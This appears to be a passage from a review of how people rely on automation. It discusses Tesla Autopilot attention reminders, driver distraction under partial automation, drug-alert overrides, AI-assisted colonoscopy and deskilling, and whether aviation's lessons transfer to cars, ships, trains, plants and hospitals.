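*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot responded to its attention reminders over a month and 12,161 miles. Like the car at Williston, these cars measured the turning force on the wheel to check for attention. If they detected no force, they showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

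Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64 per cent. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to stop the warning before it escalated, a few of them by using a knee. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and by the fourth week drivers let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

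The change in where drivers looked was less alarming. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the car's display fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road can have changed very little. The researchers analysed behaviour only around the reminders and did not compare it with manual driving. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the first reminders with clear enough video, so a rise in reminders is poor evidence of inattention. Drivers also differed greatly, with one of the 14 accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

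### Whether the automation causes the distraction

Comparing the same drivers with and without automation is the best way to find out whether it makes them more distracted. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, using four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers did things other than driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off.

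Drivers choose when to switch the automation on. If they use it on empty roads and drive by hand in heavy traffic, they will be more distracted with it on even if it has no effect on them, because they have more time to use a phone on an empty road.

A study of 30 commuters in Utah addressed this problem by asking them to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day a week. On the other days, they did more unrelated things with the automation on than off, as in the other research. But on the days without automation, they did about as many as they did with it on. Signs of tiredness and fidgeting followed the same pattern. AAA Foundation (2023) reports that drivers in its six-to-eight-week study used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time, and less when driving was demanding. The driving they did by hand on days when they could choose was therefore probably harder than average.

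The Utah commuters also used their phones more with each week of the study, whether or not the automation was on. Two of the three Volvo groups became more distracted when driving by hand too. People relax in any unfamiliar car as they get used to it, so some of what looks like growing trust in automation may be growing familiarity with the car.

The control days do not prove that automation is harmless. Thirty drivers are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they texted more with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, though the control days did not confirm that the automation was the reason. The AAA Foundation also found that drivers paid less attention under automation after six weeks' experience than before, at least on simpler roads. The same amount of distraction could be more or less dangerous with automation, depending on how often the system misses something,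 and none of these studies had enough crashes to show which.

The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan for a larger study, using recordings of more than 230 drivers over up to 18 months each. The researchers will examine whether people switch the automation on because they are about to do something distracting or are getting sleepy. If so, distraction would sometimes be a reason for using the automation rather than a result of it.

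### What drivers believe their cars can do

Researchers use surveys to learn what drivers expect the car to do, because cameras record only what drivers do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of owners of systems that stay on when the driver steers a little and systems that switch off. Most drivers thought that their system shared the steering, whether or not it did.

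This mistake could lead to mode confusion. A driver might steer round a pothole and wrongly assume the car is still keeping to its lane. Drivers whose systems switched off when they steered were also less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in awkward situations. The two groups owned different cars, so the design may not fully explain the difference, but it is plausible that people avoid touching the wheel if doing so turns off a feature they like.

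In an older survey, from 2022, IIHS questioned about 600 regular users. CBT News reports that 53 per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel, which may partly explain its higher figure. These were early users of systems that have since changed, so the percentages are not a good guide to drivers today. They also don't show how many drivers believed their cars were self-driving, since someone may know a system's limits and take the risk anyway.

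### Why doctors dismiss drug warnings

Doctors respond to drug warnings much as ships' officers respond to chart alarms. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*, examined three years of computer warnings at a large American teaching hospital. Doctors and other staff overrode 73 per cent of the warnings about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions.

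The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 60 per cent of them appropriate. The share was 98 per cent for warnings about duplicate prescriptions and 96.5 per cent for allergy warnings, but only 2.2 per cent for warnings to change a drug or dose because of a patient's kidney function.

Overriding a warning can be reasonable because the doctor often has information that the software lacks. The record may list an allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken safely, or the doctor may have a good reason to prescribe two similar painkillers. Reading a warning also takes time and attention. If 19 warnings in 20 do not apply, a doctor may be right to dismiss 19 in 20, as long as they heed the one that does apply.

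The kidney warnings suggest that doctors often fail to do this. The staff who dismissed the overdose warning for Pablo Garcia, the boy who received 39 antibiotic tablets, were also used to warnings that did not matter. A hospital's overall override rate is therefore a poor measure of how careful its doctors are. A rate for each type of warning is more useful, because the hospital can then remove the warnings that doctors are nearly always right to dismiss and make the others harder to miss.

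### Colonoscopy: did doctors lose skill in three months?

The most discussed field evidence on loss of skill comes from Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths during the examination. They then used it only on randomly chosen dates, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

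*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared the three months before the change with the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without its help | 648 | 22.4% |
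| After AI arrived, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. A lasting fall would matter to patients because a missed adenoma can become a cancer.

Whether AI was used depended on the date of the examination, so doctors could not save their easier patients for one method. This makes the comparison between the last two rows of the table more reliable, but not the comparison with the months before. The patients who came in the winter were different and may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did 1,382 examinations after the change, compared with 795 before it, and busier doctors may search less carefully.

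The result with AI partly supports this objection. Randomised trials have generally found that such software increases detection, yet these doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Something seems to have lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI. A loss of skill could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or the workload.

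Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill they had used for years. A change of habit seems more likely, because doctors used to a marker appearing on the screen may search less actively when it is absent. This would still be over-reliance and could harm patients, but it should fade after a few weeks without the AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could check whether AI was responsible at all by looking at similar centres that did not introduce it during the same months. If detection fell just as much there, something other than AI must have caused the fall.

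## Whether the aviation lessons transfer

Some people worry that helpful machines may erode doctors' skills, as airlines worried about pilots forty years earlier. Such parallels have persuaded many researchers that other industries can borrow aviation's remedies as well as its warnings. But even if people respond to automation in much the same way everywhere, they may need different remedies. A remedy that works for two trained pilots with minutes to respond may be useless to a lone driver with five seconds.

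### The case for transfer

Stephen Casner, a NASA researcher, and Edwin Hutchins, of the University of California, San Diego, have argued most strongly that aviation's lessons apply to driving. They wrote in 2019 that drivers now show the problems that pilots showed in the 1980s, when pilots had begun to treat warning systems as their main way of monitoring a flight instead of as a backup. In 1988 an airline crew chatted before take-off and forgot to set the wing flaps. The device that should have warned them was not working, and 14 people died. Experiments have found drivers relying on their cars' warnings in the same way.

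Pilots were often surprised by what their automation did, and in one survey 40 per cent of drivers reported that their car had startled them or done something they did not expect. Like an autopilot, a car's automated steering or speed system can be off, ready or active, and it can switch between these states with only a subtle signal.

The airlines' first response was to add pages to the manual. The Boeing 727 manual had 342 pages in 1970, and the Airbus A320 manual now has about 2,700. Casner and Hutchins think this achieved little and that carmakers are doing the same. They think automation-related crashes became rare because pilots were taught how the automation works, how it affects their attention, and how sharing the work with a machine changes the job. They propose a similar course for drivers, which would cover, for example, how to tell which functions are active and how quickly attention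 fades when a machine is in control.

Even some researchers who are wary of copying aviation accept part of this argument. Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, list boredom, overload and over-reliance among the causes of aircraft accidents, and note that none of these is unique to flying. Gawron warns in MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, the introduction to a series of reviews, that a generation of aviation research is being forgotten as engineers retire.

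### Did the training make flying safer?

Casner and Hutchins infer that training helped from the timing of the fall in crashes. By their account, the American crash rate stopped improving after the 1960s and stayed flat from 1983 to 1996, while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet. The rate fell to its present low level in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as airlines adopted the new training. They add that little else changed in those years, with no new regulations and few changes to the cockpit.

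The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the rate of fatal accidents fell by about 65 per cent over nearly the same period.

But much else did change. In March 2000 the FAA (2000) issued a rule on a better terrain warning system that looks ahead of the aircraft and alerts the crew much earlier. SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006), a report to an industry safety team, cites two government studies which found that this equipment could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they analysed. The FAA also began introducing non-punitive reporting schemes in the late 1990s. It credits the fall to a combination of the safety team's work, new aircraft, regulations and other activities.

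Newer aircraft designs may have greatly reduced fatal accidents. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares generations of jets. Fatal crashes into terrain were 87 per cent less frequent in jets with electronic displays and flight computers than in the generation before. In the next generation, whose computers keep the pilot within safe limits, fatal losses of control were a further 91 per cent less frequent. Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells such jets. Newer aircraft may also belong to airlines with better training and maintenance, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to design. The figures still suggest that more automation, as well as better teaching about it, made flying safer.

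Data over a longer period also weaken the argument from timing. The figures below, for airlines in rich countries, come from slides by the MIT researcher Arnold Barnett, published by the aviation research group NEXTOR (2019).

| Period | Risk of death per flight | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 1 in 400,000 | |
| 1970–79 | 1 in 1 million | 2.5 times |
| 1980–89 | 1 in 4 million | 4 times |
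| 1990–99 | 1 in 6 million | 1.5 times |
| 2000–07 | 1 in 10 million | 1.7 times |
| 2008–15 | 1 in 22 million | 2.2 times |

Casner and Hutchins's account fits the slow progress of the 1990s but not the largest improvement, which came in the 1980s, before most of the teaching they describe. The risk per passenger worldwide also fell in every decade from 1968 to 2017, according to MIT News.

Fatal air crashes also declined before new training rules were in place. The FAA started revising its pilot training rules in 1999 and had still not finished in 2012, according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Air Crash Decline Presents Safety Challenge* (2012). This does not show that training was unimportant, because airlines were free to improve their courses without waiting for the new rules, and many did.

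Training probably helped, but these dates don't show how much. A count of all crashes also includes many that had nothing to do with automation. A better test would count only crashes that involved confusion about the automation, and compare airlines that adopted the training early with those that adopted it late.

### How the sectors differ

Young and colleagues call the aviation context "relatively simple" compared with the road. A few equations describe how an aircraft moves, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. A driver has to deal with cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers, any of whom may do something unexpected.

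Papadimitriou and colleagues add that pilots and ships' officers usually have more time than drivers, and work in teams. The table extends the comparison to plants and hospitals. Its entries describe typical cases, and individual ones vary widely.

| | Airliners | Cars | Trains | Ships | Process plants | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Often minutes | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours | Under a second to hours |
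| Training | Rigorous and repeated, for each type of aircraft | One driving test, with little on automation | Rigorous and repeated | Certificates, of uneven value for electronic charts | By the employer; licensed in nuclear plants | Long for the profession, short for each device |
| Operators | Two pilots | One driver | One driver and a control room | A team, but often one officer at night | A control-room crew | A changing team, or a patient at home |
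| Traffic | Sparse and controlled | Dense and mixed | Controlled by signals | Sparse except near ports and in straits | None, but many linked processes | None, but many patients at once |
| Standardisation | High within a type | Low between makes | Varies by line | Varies by ship | Most plants differ | Devices differ, and so do patients |
| Selection of users | Strict | Almost any adult | Strict | Certified officers | Chosen by the employer | Qualified staff, but also patients |
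| Who investigates | Independent national bodies | Mostly police; national bodies take a few cases | Independent national bodies | National bodies | Regulators or special panels | Mostly hospitals and manufacturers |

Cars differ from airliners in almost every row of the table. Remedies that depend on selecting operators, training them repeatedly and having them work in pairs should therefore transfer best to railways, ships and control rooms, and worst to private cars.

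Aviation does not always offer a single model to copy. Airbus has favoured "hard" automation, which can overrule the pilot to keep the aircraft within safe limits, and Boeing "soft" automation, which the pilot can overrule. Young and colleagues looked at about twenty years of serious accidents to modern jets and judged nine to be related to automation, six in Airbus aircraft and three in Boeings. They did not adjust for how many aircraft each company had in service or how often these flew, so the count does not show which approach is safer. Accidents outside aviation, such as those at Three Mile Island and Shady Grove, also provide evidence for both approaches.

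### Why doctors hesitate

Doctors who object to copying aviation often begin by arguing that patients vary more than aircraft do. Aircraft of one type respond to the same input in nearly the same way, but a dose of morphine that relieves one patient's pain may stop another's breathing. A surgeon may also be unable to postpone an operation on a dying patient the way an airline can cancel a flight in bad weather. Medical staff therefore need more freedom than pilots to depart from a standard procedure.

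Copying checklists has had mixed results. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario and found a much smaller fall, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Critics see this as evidence that a list achieves little by itself. Supporters reply that some hospitals may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. Both explanations can be true, and both imply that a hospital should expect little from adopting a checklist without changing how its staff work.

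Team training has somewhat better support. Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in American veterans' hospitals that had trained their operating teams in methods from aviation, and by 7 per cent in those that had not yet done so. The hospitals were not randomly assigned to the training, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

None of these studies was about automation. A checklist can prevent an automation accident only if it includes the right item. The nurse who checked Danielle McCray's pain pump, for example, did not check the setting that mattered.

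### A review of 74 studies

Papadimitriou and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to decide which findings transfer between kinds of transport. They reviewed 41 studies of roads, 21 of aviation, 9 of shipping and 3 of railways, and gave each finding one of three grades:

- **Transferable:** studies of at least two kinds of transport agree, or there is a lot of research on at least one and no obvious reason why the others should differ.
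- **Potentially transferable:** studies of at least two kinds partly disagree, or there is a lot of research on one but some reason to think that the others differ.
- **Not transferable:** there is little research, or research on only one kind of transport, or the differences are large, or the finding is irrelevant elsewhere.

They judged that the general dangers of over-reliance and the benefits of training would transfer. They did not think teamwork training would transfer to roads and railways, where one person usually drives.

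The rules are sensible as a first sorting, but a finding can be graded "not transferable" either because someone has shown that it fails elsewhere or because nobody has checked. A finding can also get the top grade because the reviewers didn't think of an obvious difference between the fields.

The grades for ships and trains are based on very little evidence. A single simulator experiment with trainee deck officers, by Pazouki and colleagues, supplied evidence on trust, situation awareness, handover and training. Five of six trained officers noticed that the autopilot had failed, compared with one of six untrained officers. If training made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

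The only railway evidence on trust that Papadimitriou and colleagues cited was the collision at Chase, Maryland. They treated it as a case of people relying too little on warnings, although marijuana use and a muffled whistle explain it at least as well. They found no railway studies of training with automation, and none devoted to handover. They also listed a training experiment under aviation, although its title places it in process control. They call their grades preliminary, and those for ships and trains are closer to hypotheses.

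*Supporting Human-Automation Interaction in the Rail Industry by Applying Lessons from Aviation* (Jones, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) compares cockpit flight computers with positive train control, the American system that can stop a train automatically. Flight computers have many modes, and pilots lose track of them. The train system has only two, so most of that trouble should not arise. But some stretches of a line may lack the equipment, and a driver might believe that the system is protecting the train when it is not. The aviation research helped to identify this danger, although its cause is particular to railways.

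### All or nothing: the cliff-edge proposal

Some researchers conclude that designers should avoid splitting control between people and machines. Young and Stanton's *To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes a "cliff-edge" principle, under which a person keeps control of a task until a machine can take over all of it with perfect reliability. Until then, designers would use the sensors that automation would rely on to help the person instead. For example, a car could warn the driver when the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short, rather than controlling the speed itself. Young and Stanton make an exception for functions such as traction control, which don't replace anything the driver consciously does.

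The best objection is that waiting may lead to more deaths. Young and Stanton acknowledge estimates that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that the estimates may leave out the new errors people make with automation, and that technology that supports drivers can save lives in the meantime.

Automatic emergency braking supports their reply, since it prevents many crashes without taking over the driving. But the demand for perfect reliability is too strict, because it would keep driverless cars off the road even if they crashed far less often than human drivers do. The objection is weaker as a defence of partial driving automation, because the estimates concern cars that drive themselves.

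The principle does not hold in every industry. British signallers kept trains closer to the timetable when they shared the work with a computer, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI. These experts had more time than a driver has, and the signallers knew their system's weaknesses. Even full automation may still involve people, as when the Waymo car in Austin sent a remote worker a question about a school bus.

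### What aviation could learn from driving

Aviation can also learn from driving. Banks, Plant and Stanton argue in *Driving aviation forward* that driving automation is now developing faster than aviation automation. Carmakers already have to decide what to do with a person who sometimes drives, sometimes monitors and sometimes does neither. Airlines would face the same question if they moved towards aircraft with one pilot or none.

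Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that road researchers also have better measures of handover: how long a driver takes to begin steering or braking after the automation switches off, and how well the driver then controls the car. They found no equally clear measures in aviation, despite its longer experience, and suggest that other industries develop their own.

### Lesson 1: people monitor reliable automation poorly

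The general lesson from aviation applies widely, including to the officers of the Royal Majesty, the drivers who crashed on the test track and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions. These people had very different training, so a common tendency is a plausible explanation. The more specific claim, that people catch fewer failures as a machine becomes more reliable, is largely untested outside aviation and the laboratory. None of these cases included a comparison between a more reliable machine and a less reliable one.

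Airlines give a second person a clear duty to monitor, and this remedy also suits ships and control rooms. Private drivers are often alone, so carmakers have to keep them involved in the driving or build systems that need less watching. The lesson from aviation must also cover disuse on ships and in hospitals, where officers silence alarms and doctors dismiss warnings partly because so many of them do not matter.

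Better monitoring does not help when the instruments are wrong, as at Yokohama, or when the harm happens in less than a second, as with the Therac-25.

### Lesson 2: a machine must show its state and changes of state

The lesson about better displays transfers best because it depends least on who the user is. The crew of the John S. McCain did not know which console controlled the steering, and many owners of partly automated cars are wrong about whether their system shares the steering with the driver. Better displays would help both trained and untrained people.

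Designers outside aviation need to add two requirements to the aviation lesson. The display should show what has actually happened, whereas the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island showed only what the valve had been ordered to do. The signals must also be few enough for people to act on, and at the Milford Haven refinery there were too many.

Even then, a clear display can mislead if the data behind it are wrong, as on the Cambrian line.

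### Lesson 3: sudden handovers fail

The evidence for this lesson is now stronger on the road than in the air. In experiments that Papadimitriou and colleagues reviewed, drivers who had less warning of a possible collision were more likely to crash. Experienced drivers needed about four to six seconds to start looking properly for hidden hazards, and inexperienced drivers needed about eight. People's estimates of other cars' speeds were still improving after twenty seconds.

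People can cope when they suddenly have to take over from automation. In several experiments, drivers who had been using automation reacted to a braking car about as fast as those driving by hand. In another, distracted drivers given five to seven seconds' notice avoided an obstacle, though they steered or braked more abruptly. Sudden handovers are still risky, and how risky they are depends on how much notice people get and what they have to do.

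At sea and in process plants, people usually have more time to take over, and the difficulty is realising that they need to. More notice would not have helped the McCain's crew, for instance.

Some automated systems should not rely on handing control to a person. Nobody could have stopped the last stage of the Iberian blackout by hand, and an insulin pump may hand control to someone who is asleep. Such systems need a safe automatic response, and stopping is not always safe.

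### Lesson 4: unused skills fade

The lesson is plausible everywhere, but the evidence for it outside aviation is weak. Nobody tested the ships' officers whose paper-chart skills seemed to be declining, and the Polish colonoscopy results may have other causes.

Regular practice is still a sensible precaution where people must back up the automation. Plant operators and ships' officers can practise in simulators, as pilots do, without putting anyone at risk. Drivers whose systems work only on motorways get practice when they drive on other roads.

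Aviation's lesson about practising manual skills needs changing for people who have never done the job by hand, such as some younger ships' officers, because they need initial training rather than a refresher. The lesson does not apply where the old manual task is no longer a workable backup. For example, a radiotherapist could not learn to judge by eye whether a beam was at the right strength.

### Lesson 5: training about the automation and one's own limits helps

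Training helps most when people experience a failure instead of only reading about one. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which 28 drivers used a collision warning system. None of those who had practised with it crashed, compared with 20 per cent (about two people) of those who had read a description and 40 per cent (about four) of those who had done neither. Each group had only nine or ten drivers. In another experiment, people who had experienced automation failures in training were less complacent afterwards.

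Practice can also be too predictable. In one study, pilots responded well to emergencies presented the way they had rehearsed them, but poorly when the same kinds of emergency came as a surprise. Railways, shipping companies and plants could copy airline training but vary the failures that trainees practise, to correct this weakness.

Training is unlikely to be the main protection for private drivers. Casner and Hutchins note that dealers' explanations vary in quality and that people borrow and rent unfamiliar cars. They also acknowledge that American schools dropped driving lessons partly because studies found that teenagers who had taken them crashed about as often as those who had not. They hope that lessons on automation would work better, since a learner can see a system make a mistake within minutes. The idea is worth testing, but carmakers should not rely on it until there is evidence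 that such lessons reduce crashes.

Even professionals remain vulnerable after training, as the officers of the Kaami and the doctors in the ChatGPT trial showed.

### Lesson 6: reporting and independent investigation prevent repeats

Aviation's best evidence for this lesson is one specific fix, not the overall fall in crashes. Pilots' reports showed that terrain warnings sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that crews were beginning to ignore them. The FAA and the airlines found what was causing the false warnings and made two changes, and pilots then reported fewer false warnings. A similar reporting system might help with the alarms that ships' officers silence.

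Aviation's approach to reporting suits railways, ships and industrial plants well, because they have employees who can report problems and organisations that can respond. NASA already handles confidential reports for some American railways. But reports are useful only if their lessons reach the people who need them, which did not happen after the incidents at Rosslyn and Davis-Besse.

The method needs more change on the road. *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), published by the American road regulator, NHTSA, describes aviation's reporting and data-sharing schemes. The airlines in the main American data-sharing scheme operate 99 per cent of the country's commercial flights. Private drivers have no employer to report to and may not know what their car was doing, so the car has to record it. Carmakers have less reason than airline crews to report problems voluntarily,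 because doing so may lead to lawsuits or recalls, so a voluntary scheme would probably miss a lot.

American hospitals and device makers already have to report serious injuries. They need another reporting scheme less than they need independent investigators who can secure a pump or a radiation machine before anyone uses it again.
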